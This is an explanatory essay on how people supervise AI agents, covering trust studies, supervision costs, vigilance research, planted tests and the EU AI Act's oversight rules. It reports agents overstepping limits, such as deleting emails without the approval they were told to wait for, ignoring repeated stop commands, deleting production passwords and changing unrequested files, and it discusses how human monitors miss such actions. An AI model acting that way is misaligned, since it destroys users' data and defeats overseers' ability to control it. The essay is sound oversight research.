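| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
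| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted the agent least on the email task, and this was by far the task on which they most wanted to be asked first. All 20 named the lack of a confirmation step as its riskiest aspect, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Submitting the wrong assignment could have had worse consequences, but on that task the agent only gave advice, which the student could check before acting. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone did not cause the reaction, and suggest that people object when an action can't be undone and other people will see it.

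However, the email is a doubtful example of overreach because the task was to send it. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review. The students wanted a preview, which agents could offer even for actions the user has requested. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so doubts about quality may explain some of the fall in trust.

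The schedule task contained a better example of minor overreach. OpenClaw saved the schedule as a file without saying so, and 8 of the 20 students wrote that this surprised them. Average trust was still 3.85, about the same as for the tasks without such a surprise. That average covers all 20 students, so it could hide a stronger reaction among the eight.

The students' distrust did not spread to the tasks that followed. Trust was 3.90 before the email and 3.95 immediately after it, and the students' wish to be asked fell below its starting level. As in Bahner and colleagues' training experiments, people seem to have been wary only of what had caused their distrust. But the later tasks gave the agent nothing to send. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, so growing familiarity with OpenClaw could have offset any lasting distrust.

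The amount of supervision the students thought the agent needed did not differ reliably between tasks. They seem to have cared more about the agent stopping at the right moment than about watching it throughout. At the end, 15 of the 20 asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. None refused to use the agent again, but nine would have limited it to low-risk personal tasks.

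### What close watching costs

Research on robots offers a way to calculate how much of a supervisor's time micromanagement uses up. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) uses the word in its title for the number of robots that one person can operate at the same time. With agents in place of robots, a common form of the calculation is

number of agents = (unattended time ÷ attention time) + 1

Unattended time is how long the supervisor can leave an agent alone, and attention time is how long each visit takes. Suppose an agent can run for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. While it runs, the supervisor has time to visit four others, so one person can run five agents. If the supervisor returns after only 5 minutes, they can visit just one other agent in between, so the total falls to two.

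Olsen and Wood's own equation uses activity time, which is how long a robot can work effectively before it needs a new command. An agent that oversteps may still have an activity time of 20 minutes, but its user no longer wants to leave it alone for that long. A more capable agent would not solve this problem unless it also stayed within its task.

The formula gives an upper limit, because two agents may need attention at once and it takes time to remember what each was doing. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied teams supervising several robots and found evidence in simulations that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity.

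Most people are probably more interested in whether watching one agent is worth the time. The agent in the earlier example saves 30 minutes per task and oversteps in one task in five, and each overstep takes five minutes to repair. Suppose each task takes the agent 20 minutes, and the 30-minute saving already accounts for one five-minute visit. Visiting every five minutes instead would add three visits per task and reduce the saving to 15 minutes. Even if the extra visits prevented every overstep, they would save only one minute of repairs per task on average.

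Close watching therefore makes no sense as a defence against minor overreach alone. It could be worthwhile if some oversteps destroy 200 hours of work, but only if it prevents most of those losses:

| Response | Worthwhile if more than one overstep in this many destroys 200 hours of work |
|---|---|
| Remove the agent's ability to delete files | 2,400 |
| Visit every five minutes, preventing every overstep | 171 |
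| Visit every five minutes, preventing half | 83 |
| Give up the agent | 83 |

The first row again assumes that all the large losses come from deletions and that the ability to delete saves only a minute per task. With these numbers, watching that prevents half of the oversteps is never the best choice, because at any rate of loss high enough to justify it, giving up the agent would be at least as good. Checking every five minutes could easily prevent fewer than half, since a deletion takes less than a second. Where a user can identify the dangerous ability and remove it, doing so sacrifices much less than watching more closely.

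Another option is to shorten each visit. The supervisor who returns every 5 minutes could run three agents instead of two if each visit took only 2.5 minutes. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested a tool for monitoring several coding agents. The 16 participants expected to supervise 1.44 more agents on average with the tool than without it, but they had little experience of running agents in parallel. One of the two who did not prefer the tool worried about giving up control and admitted "not thinking as hard", which suggests that some of the time saved may come from checking less.

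### Checking as a source of fatigue

The formula counts only the time spent checking, but checking may also make people worse at it. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Help Hurts*, studied 60 people doing three Python programming tasks. They compared working without AI to using the same model in three ways: suggestions in the code, a chat window and structured prompting. People with AI help reported a lower workload, finished faster and wrote more correct code.

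However, stress and fatigue rose during the tasks, and part of the rise was associated with the work of checking. The researchers estimated this work from failed runs, the time before people first tried to run the code, rewriting, pauses and switches between windows. These also happen when a task is difficult, so the measure may partly reflect that difficulty. The experiment mostly covered a single session, so it can't show whether the fatigue builds up over weeks.

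*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased workload when people were trying to understand code. The two results may differ because the tasks differ. When AI writes code, it can save the user more work than checking the code adds. Someone who wants to understand existing code still has to read it, and also has to compare the AI's explanation with their own. The increase in workload was about the same for people with more and less experience of Java, the programming language used in the experiment.

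Looking for overreach is probably more like understanding code than writing it. An agent that does a task well saves its user the work of doing it, but the user still has to find out what else the agent accessed or changed. Being responsible for the result adds pressure. One software worker interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) had to work harder with AI because they were accountable for its output and had to read it line by line.

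### How practitioners cope

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, the researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They could choose several of the ways of supervising an agent in this table:

| Way of supervising | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupt or redirect the agent while it works | 69.2% |
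| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let it run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |

Many people evidently use more than one of these. 70.1% said they watched more closely when a task was important or risky, and 31.8% said they relaxed after an agent had been reliable several times. Adjusting their attention this way makes sense if they can tell in advance which tasks are risky, but the risk is not always obvious. The coding agent that deleted the production passwords in Qu and colleagues' example had only been asked to clean up a folder.

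Close supervision also seems hard to keep up. A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 42.1% said they sometimes skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or read less of it because of time, fatigue or too much information. Although 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. These answers are self-reported, and people may not like to admit carelessness, so the true figures could be worse.

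One interviewee read and approved each request by hand and called this exhausting. Another, with three hours left to deliver some work, planned to read nothing and only test whether the program ran. That test would not reveal unrequested changes elsewhere.

Two interviewees described overreach that no permission prompt had stopped, because the agents already had technical permission for what they did. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. The other gave full permission and sometimes found extra files and an altered README, the file that introduces a project. Limits set in advance prevent this kind of overstep only if they are narrow. Otherwise, someone has to read the changes afterwards.

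The interviews and survey suggest that people who watch their agents closely can become exhausted. Someone who starts by reading everything may skim after a few months, even if they still consider themselves careful. Neither the interviews nor the survey measured how many oversteps people caught, so they can't show whether close watchers caught more than the rest.

### Managing people and managing agents

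Employers have long had to decide how closely to supervise staff. The burden on the supervisor is probably similar with agents, because someone who checks four pieces of work an hour has less time for anything else, whoever produced them. But employees usually need less supervision as they learn the job, while an agent may repeat last week's overstep unless somebody has recorded the correction where the agent will use it. This is a good reason to change the agent's instructions, as many of Mittal and colleagues' participants did.

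Findings about how control affects people's motivation do not carry over to AI agents. In an experiment published in 2006, the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld let one person either demand a minimum contribution from another or leave the amount up to them. Many people gave less when a minimum was imposed, apparently because they took it as a sign of distrust. This is a reason for managers to be cautious about controlling employees, but not a reason to expect an agent to do worse work because its user watches it or limits what it can do.

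The finding might still apply to the human supervisor. A company that requires its staff to approve every action by an agent is controlling the staff as well as the agent. If the staff take the rule as a sign of distrust, or as a way of making them responsible for the agent's mistakes, they may click "approve" without checking the action. None of these studies tested this, but researchers could by comparing people who choose to review each action with people whose employer requires it.

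## Airport screeners and planted threats

A company can require its staff to approve every action an agent takes, but it can't tell from their approvals whether they would notice a serious overstep, because months may pass without one. Airports have the same problem with the screeners who check X-ray images of bags. Bombs and guns are so rare that many airports add fake ones to the images, both to keep screeners alert and to find out how many they catch. Companies could test the people who supervise agents in a similar way. An agent's minor oversteps might already help keep supervisors alert by regularly giving them something to find.

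### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied British radar operators, who lost about 10 to 15% of their efficiency after 30 minutes. The air force shortened their shifts as a result. In his laboratory version of the task, people watched a pointer move round a dial in small jumps, about one a second, and pressed a button whenever it made a double jump. They typically did this for two hours and detected noticeably fewer double jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

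*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviews research on tasks such as watching a dial. It concludes that these tasks are demanding, even though they look easy. People become more distressed and less engaged as they watch, especially when the task is difficult. Researchers once blamed poor performance on a lack of stimulation, and they still disagree about why performance declines over time. Helton and Russell (2015) describe a dispute between those who blame boredom and those who blame a drain on specific mental resources. If boredom is the cause, giving a supervisor more to do could help, but if the task is already draining, the extra work would make things worse.

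*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the double jumps in Mackworth's clock test lasted only a moment, whereas a medical scan or an X-ray of a bag stays on the screen until the viewer moves on. Supervising an agent can be like either task, because the agent's log scrolls past whether or not anyone is reading it, while a permission prompt stays up until someone answers it.

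### Why people miss rare threats

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can look at each image for as long as they like. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported this "prevalence effect" in 2005, after volunteers searched artificial images of baggage. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Radiologists and professional baggage screeners show the effect too.

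Rare targets mainly change how much evidence people need before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between searches in which about half of the images contained a target and searches in which 1–30% did. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, perhaps because weak results went unpublished, so the true shift may be smaller.

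A worked example shows why people might raise their threshold. Suppose a screener catches 90% of threats and wrongly stops 10% of harmless bags. If the same screener raises the threshold until the catch rate is 65%, a typical figure for rare targets, the wrongful stops fall to about 1.5%. For 1,000 bags with 20 threats among them, the results are:

| | Threshold | Sensitivity | Threats caught (of 20) | Harmless bags stopped (of 980) |
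|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.28 | 2.56 | 18 | 98 |
| After | 2.18 | 2.56 | 13 | 14 |

The higher threshold reduces total mistakes from 100 to 21. It is the better choice unless missing a threat is more than about 17 times as bad as stopping a harmless bag. Missing a bomb is obviously that much worse, and so is failing to stop an agent that is about to delete a company's only copy of its data. A supervisor who tries only to be right as often as possible will therefore let too many serious oversteps through.

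Inattention may also play a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) base the claim in their title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, on an experiment with 60 people. Someone whose mind has wandered may just answer "nothing there", which produces more misses and fewer false alarms, much as a higher threshold does.

Feedback can make the prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger threshold shift in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people sorting items into categories sometimes do the reverse and widen a category as examples of it become rarer. A supervisor who did this would start objecting to trivial edits once the serious oversteps had stopped, which could lead to micromanagement. But researchers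 have not reliably found this widening in search tasks.

The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and his colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of images in which targets were common and people received feedback. This remedy also increased false alarms.

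### False guns in real luggage

Airports use a similar method called threat image projection, which merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a passenger's bag. After responding, the screener learns that the threat was false. Airports record the share of these images that each screener catches. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose share falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

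There is some evidence that the system improves detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which detection rose at airports that had adopted the system compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said the system made their work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and outside researchers can't easily check because the system's performance data are classified.

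The false threats do not always look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 of them. Of these, 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems appeared in 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those with the threat in a bag. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

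Regular screeners might also come to recognise particular guns from the stored images, because the system at this airport used each image about 376 times on average over a year. The study didn't test this.

Screeners there caught 88% of the false threats. By contrast, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The two figures are not directly comparable, but airport managers who knew only the first would have little idea how often their staff might catch a real smuggler. The recorded score is also only a catch rate, so a screener can raise it by stopping more bags.

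### What planted targets do in the laboratory

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. Only 25 of 250 ordinary images contained a T. In one condition, the researchers mixed in another 50 images that all contained a T, and pointed out the T after each response. Students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, with no increase in false alarms.

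These planted targets raised the share of images containing a T from 10% to 25%, a far higher rate than an airport or a company could manage. If one agent action in 1,000 were seriously wrong, reaching 25% would take about one planted action for every three real ones. The experiment doesn't show whether a few tests a week would help.

The benefit was also narrow. In the second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students found more of that letter in the ordinary images but no more of the other. A possible explanation comes from eye tracking in a third experiment, where planting made students look first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared most often in the tests but did not make them examine more of each image. An airport that planted only guns might therefore do little to improve the detection of bombs.

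Planting threats may also be no better than adding a second screener. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting scans with known answers did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

### Minor oversteps as natural tests

An agent's own minor oversteps might keep a supervisor alert in the same way. They are frequent enough, since about one run in five contained overreach in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, close to the 25% that helped Becker's students. Disasters are rare, but a supervisor who looks for any departure from the task will regularly find something. Minor oversteps are also completely realistic. Their irregular timing may help too, since operators watched a system more closely when its reliability varied than when it was constant.

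A supervisor who misses a minor overstep usually never learns of it. In Becker and colleagues' fourth experiment, planted targets helped even without feedback, but only for the letter that appeared in 80% of the tests. The students missed about 30% of the planted targets, and the ones they missed couldn't make targets seem more common. A company could partly fix this by comparing the agent's log with the task afterwards and showing supervisors what they had overlooked.

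Minor oversteps could also train people to look for the wrong thing. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that people searching for two kinds of target missed the rarer kind more often. Practice with minor oversteps probably carries over to serious ones more when the actions look alike. For example, an unrequested deletion looks much the same in a log whether it removes a promotion or a password file. In Wolfe's experiment with bursts of common targets, the bursts helped even though the guns and knives in them differed from those in the rest of the search.

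The main objection is that supervisors usually don't respond to a minor overstep as they should to a serious one. A screener who sees a false gun has to stop the bag, exactly as with a real one, but a supervisor who sees an unrequested edit to a comment usually lets it stand, often sensibly. After 50 such edits, the supervisor has had plenty of practice at noticing oversteps and approving them. Minor overreach is therefore a poor substitute for planted tests, even if it makes people look more often.

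### What 40 tests would tell the owner of an agent

Deliberate tests avoid this problem because the owner decides which actions the supervisor ought to refuse. The owner could copy Anthropic's study of Claude Code and replace the text of an ordinary permission prompt with a dangerous command, so approving it does no harm.

If a supervisor catches 30 of 40 planted actions, the catch rate is 75%. The 95% interval, which allows for luck in so small a sample, runs from about 60% to 86%. More tests narrow it slowly:

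| Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53–89% |
| 30 of 40 | 75% | 60–86% |
| 75 of 100 | 75% | 66–82% |
| 300 of 400 | 75% | 71–79% |

Forty tests are enough to rule out both a very low catch rate and a nearly perfect one. If the agent attempted 20 serious oversteps a year and the supervisor caught them at the same rate as the tests, about five would get through, though the interval runs from three to eight.

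Forty tests are too few to reveal most changes. A supervisor who caught 30 of 40 in spring and 24 of 40 in autumn may have become less attentive or may just have been unlucky. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 75% to 60%, the owner would need about 150 tests in each period. Combining ten supervisors' results would reach that number much sooner, but would show only how the team as a whole was doing.

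The owner should also record how often the supervisor refuses ordinary actions. Since nearly all ordinary actions are acceptable, the refusal rate is a fair estimate of the wrongful block rate. A supervisor who catches 75% of the tests and refuses 3% of ordinary actions has a sensitivity of 2.56. One who catches 75% but refuses 20% has a sensitivity of only 1.52, and much of that catch rate comes from general suspicion.

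AI companies could publish such results about their own reviewers. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies report how often human reviewers escalate the synthetic attack records they receive.

### Planted errors in an AI's assessments

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and scored them unaided. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each one. The researchers had changed some scores by at least two points. They warned the reviewers that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

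The analysis included 26 planted errors, all of which reviewers could have checked against the video. Reviewers disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and with correct scores 10% of the time, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, which were the largest.

Rarity is unlikely to explain the low catch rate, because the researchers altered more than a quarter of all the scores. Judging a lesson is also less clear-cut than spotting a gun, and the reviewers' own unaided scores often differed. Every reviewer saw planted errors, so the trial shows how many they caught but not whether planting errors made them more attentive. The trial also did not involve an agent taking actions.

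### Extra work and lost trust

Planted tests can take little time to answer. Two a day would add up to 40 in a working month, and at 12 seconds each, the pace of Yan's slower group, a supervisor would spend eight minutes answering them. Supervisors could lose more time investigating the tests they catch. At 20 minutes each, the 30 caught tests would take ten hours, so the system should reveal a test as soon as the supervisor has answered it.

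Hidden tests can also damage trust. A supervisor who mistakes a test for a real attempt to delete a database may stop using the agent for work it does well. One who discovers the tests by accident may assume that the next alarming request is another test and treat it casually. Telling staff that tests will occur, but not when, would avoid the deception, though it might make them more careful than usual.

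Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting known errors in agents' output and suggest that a person who misses one could be given a break, a change of duties or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, since employers could use the results to judge staff. The monitoring is also subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Airport screeners already have a reason to look for badly merged images.

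A single miss is also weak evidence that someone's attention has slipped. A supervisor who steadily catches 75% of tests still misses one in four, and will miss two in a row about 6% of the time. If every miss led to retraining, most people would be sent for it because of bad luck.

Making tests harmless to the people who fail them also has risks. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) studied the fake phishing emails that companies send to see whether employees click on a dangerous link. Those who clicked saw a friendly educational page and faced no penalty. The results suggest that this can embolden people to click again, and that more frequent testing could make the problem worse. The effect almost disappeared when the page made a stronger psychological impression and gave employees a specific script for reporting suspicious emails. Likewise, a supervisor who approves a planted deletion should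 immediately be shown which detail gave it away, what a real one would have destroyed and how to stop the agent next time.

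## The European Union's requirement of human oversight

European rules require screeners at many airports to catch a minimum share of fake threats. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also relies on attentive people. Its Article 14 lists what the people who oversee a "high-risk" AI system must be able to do, but the Act sets no minimum for what they must catch.

### What overseers must be able to do

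The law splits responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the company or public body that uses it. Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

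Article 14 lists five abilities, each of which depends on something about the overseer that can fade:

| The overseer must be able to | This depends on | Signs that it has faded |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice anomalies | An up-to-date picture of the system, and attention | Missing planted tests |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Readiness to doubt output that looks right | Reviews get shorter, or take no longer for complicated actions |
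| Interpret the output correctly | Knowledge of the work itself | Asking fewer questions, or being unable to explain a recent approval |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Authority, and a belief that refusing has some effect | Refusing less often although the agent is no better |
| Intervene or stop the system | Noticing in time, and having a stop that works | Slow or failed stops in drills |

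Besides planted tests, Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking review times, disagreements and requests for information. These signs are more ambiguous than missed tests. For example, reviews can get faster because the reviewer has learned the job.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the duty about automation bias is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They warn that providers may treat it as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. Such a paragraph would probably achieve little, since most students in the life-support simulation who had only been told that the aid might fail still didn't notice its first miss in time.

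Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice isn't enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But a lack of awareness is hard to prove, since one bad approval rarely shows bias and for many decisions nobody can be certain what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the records, for instance by checking the time stamps on decisions. An expert who found 200 approvals made two seconds apart would have a strong case. Article 14 doesn't require planted tests, but they could also provide many decisions whose right answers are known.

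Article 14 also makes the provider responsible for addressing automation bias, even though tiredness and workload are largely under the deployer's control. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers have a similar duty under Article 26, though that article does not mention automation bias. They also warn that providers could go too far, for example by adding expressions of doubt to a system's output to make people more critical. This could make overseers quicker to object without making them better at telling correct output from incorrect output.

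### Which systems it covers, and from when

A system can be high-risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It may be a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of such a product. Or its intended use may be on a list in the Act, which includes sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. The Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

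Ordinary coding agents and inbox assistants are not on the list. However, the draft guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system from the rules, because the reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that splitting an agent into parts does not avoid the classification either.

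The deployer's duties do not apply to people using AI for purely personal purposes. An agent could therefore fall under the oversight rules when a recruiter uses it to rank applicants, but the recruiter would have no such duties when using it to tidy a private inbox.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment adopted in July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

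| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The main reason was a delay in writing technical standards. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others are still in development. Providers therefore don't yet have an official standard for showing that human oversight works.

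Official guidance is also incomplete. The Commission's draft guidelines are not binding and cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, already has a guideline devoted to Article 14.

The amendment also weakened a more general duty. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The stricter requirement for trained overseers of high-risk systems remains.

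### An attentive user without a working stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, noticed that her agent was overstepping but could not stop it in time. She had been using OpenClaw to manage email, and TechBriefly (2026) reports that it had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. She then connected it to her main inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete and wait for her approval, but it deleted more than 200 emails without it.

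Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*. Compaction replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary to make room for new text. The larger inbox probably made this more likely, so weeks of good behaviour on the small one were weak evidence of how the agent would behave on the larger one.

The agent ignored repeated commands to stop. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb" (Fortune, 2026). She told the agent in a message that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

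Yue had set a limit, watched the agent and noticed the problem, so paying closer attention would have helped her little. She lacked the fifth ability listed in Article 14, which is to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Messaging the agent to stop is a poor substitute because it works only if the agent follows the instruction. Killing the processes worked, and it did not require the agent's cooperation.

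The damage before a stop takes effect is roughly

actions lost = actions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to stop)

In an invented example, an agent deletes two emails a second, and its user notices after 10 seconds but needs another 90 to reach the computer and stop it. The user loses 200 emails. Noticing twice as fast would save only 10 of them, while a phone button that stopped the agent within 5 seconds of the user noticing would save 170. Limiting the agent to 10 deletions a minute would save about 183, even without a faster stop.

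### Supervising an agent on deceptive websites

Having a way to stop the agent does not guarantee that people will use it well. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 16 website tasks, each with one manipulative feature, such as a box ticked in advance to share personal data. An agent that leaves the box ticked gives away data its user never agreed to share. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight by watching recordings. Letting a recording play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as refusal.

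Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks. Their detailed results show that people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising in 10 tasks, equally often in 4 and less often in 2. Average avoidance across all the tasks rose from 72% to 85%.

Much of that success may be due to the agent. When the researchers had tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask its user about the other five. Splitting the results along those lines gives these averages:

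| Tasks | People working alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 11 in which Operator had avoided the manipulation | 90% | 98% |
| 5 in which Operator had stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

If the recordings matched the earlier test, people fell for nearly half of the manipulations that the agent had referred to them. They did better than people working alone, but perhaps only because they were more willing to refuse. Many ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, without identifying the manipulation. Every website was manipulative, so the study could not measure how often they would wrongly block the agent.

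Supervising also narrowed people's attention. Some looked only at the item the agent had chosen, and two checked only the tab it had opened. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices, which makes it difficult to meet Article 14's requirement to interpret the output correctly. People reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of the tasks they did alone, a small difference.

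### Supporting supervisors or giving them less to review

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who leave work to an agent practise it less and become worse at judging it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, since people get less practice as automation improves but must still step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals could make later agents harder to supervise. If developers treat approval as a sign of good work, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim.

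They want developers and deployers to take on more of the burden. Developers could have users write down their own decision before they see the agent's, or ask them at important moments what evidence would change their mind. Deployers could provide breaks, move people between tasks and drop output targets that discourage careful review. Deployers could also ensure that the person approving an action does not benefit from it. These measures would make the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires somewhat more concrete.

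The evidence that agents weaken these abilities is still limited. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on self-reports and on an early study of brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. That study didn't measure how well people supervise agents. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers caught more defects in the second round, after seeing what they had missed in the first. Supervision may therefore improve people's judgement if they get feedback, at least in the short term.

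Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions while the user is still trying to follow its plan. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adapt. The first argument explains why adapting may be harder, but not why it would fail. They also argue that the prospect of better-aligned agents doesn't make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has demonstrated such agents and the legal requirements already exist.

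Another approach is to let automated checks handle routine actions and leave a few important decisions to people. Tang and colleagues would reserve actions such as disclosing personal data and accepting legal terms for people. McClune (2026) argues in the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* that the human in the loop "needs a real job". Mitchell and colleagues also support automated checks and limits on what agents may do alone, so the two approaches overlap. They differ mainly on whether leaving people fewer decisions is enough to keep them capable.

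Article 14 seems to allow this approach. It requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not require a person to approve every action. The strictest rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

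The objection is that people who see only a few cases get less practice. The European Parliament raised a similar concern while the law was being drafted, warning that people who trust AI more than their own judgement may miss chances to gain experience and improve their skills. One reply is that approving hundreds of harmless actions is poor practice anyway. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in their sessions than early on. Mitchell and colleagues also propose that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. Planted tests could provide extra cases with feedback.

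These replies don't fully answer the objection, because someone who sees only suspicious actions may forget what normal ones look like. Reviewing a small random sample of the actions the filter let through would help, and would also reveal some of the filter's mistakes.

### A review budget

A filter is worth using if it helps the reviewer stop more serious overreach, even if it misses some. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day, of which 4 are serious overreach. A reviewer who checks everything and catches 15% of the serious actions stops 0.6 a day on average. Suppose a filter instead sends the reviewer 40 actions, including 3 of the 4 serious ones. If the reviewer catches 60% of those 3, they stop 1.8 a day on average, three times as many, even though nobody reviews the fourth. These numbers are illustrative, although the 15% catch rate is close to the 13.6% that Anthropic measured.

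The filter stops more serious overreach than full review if

share of serious overreach the filter refers × catch rate on referred actions > catch rate when reviewing everything

Here the filter refers 75% of the serious overreach, so the reviewer needs to catch more than 20% of what they see (0.15 ÷ 0.75). If the reviewer caught 60%, the filter would only need to refer more than 25% (0.15 ÷ 0.60).

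The catch rate may be higher on the shorter list, for two reasons. A reviewer with 40 minutes a day has one minute for each of 40 actions but six seconds for each of 400. Serious overreach also makes up 7.5% of the shorter list, compared with 1% of the longer one, and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. But Yan's participants blocked no more overreach when they saw fewer prompts, so a company should measure the catch rate instead of assuming it will rise.

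The filter could instead refuse all 40 actions automatically. That would stop 3 serious oversteps a day rather than 1.8, but it would also block 37 other actions. If the reviewer would have approved all 37, automatic refusal is better only when letting one serious overstep through does more harm than about 31 unnecessary refusals (37 ÷ 1.2).

Small oversteps can use up the reviewer's time. Suppose the filter also sends the reviewer 60 small oversteps a day, such as unrequested edits to comments, so the list grows to 100 actions. Serious oversteps fall to 3% of the list, and the reviewer has 24 seconds for each action. If this lowers the catch rate to 20%, the reviewer stops 0.6 serious oversteps a day, no more than without the filter.

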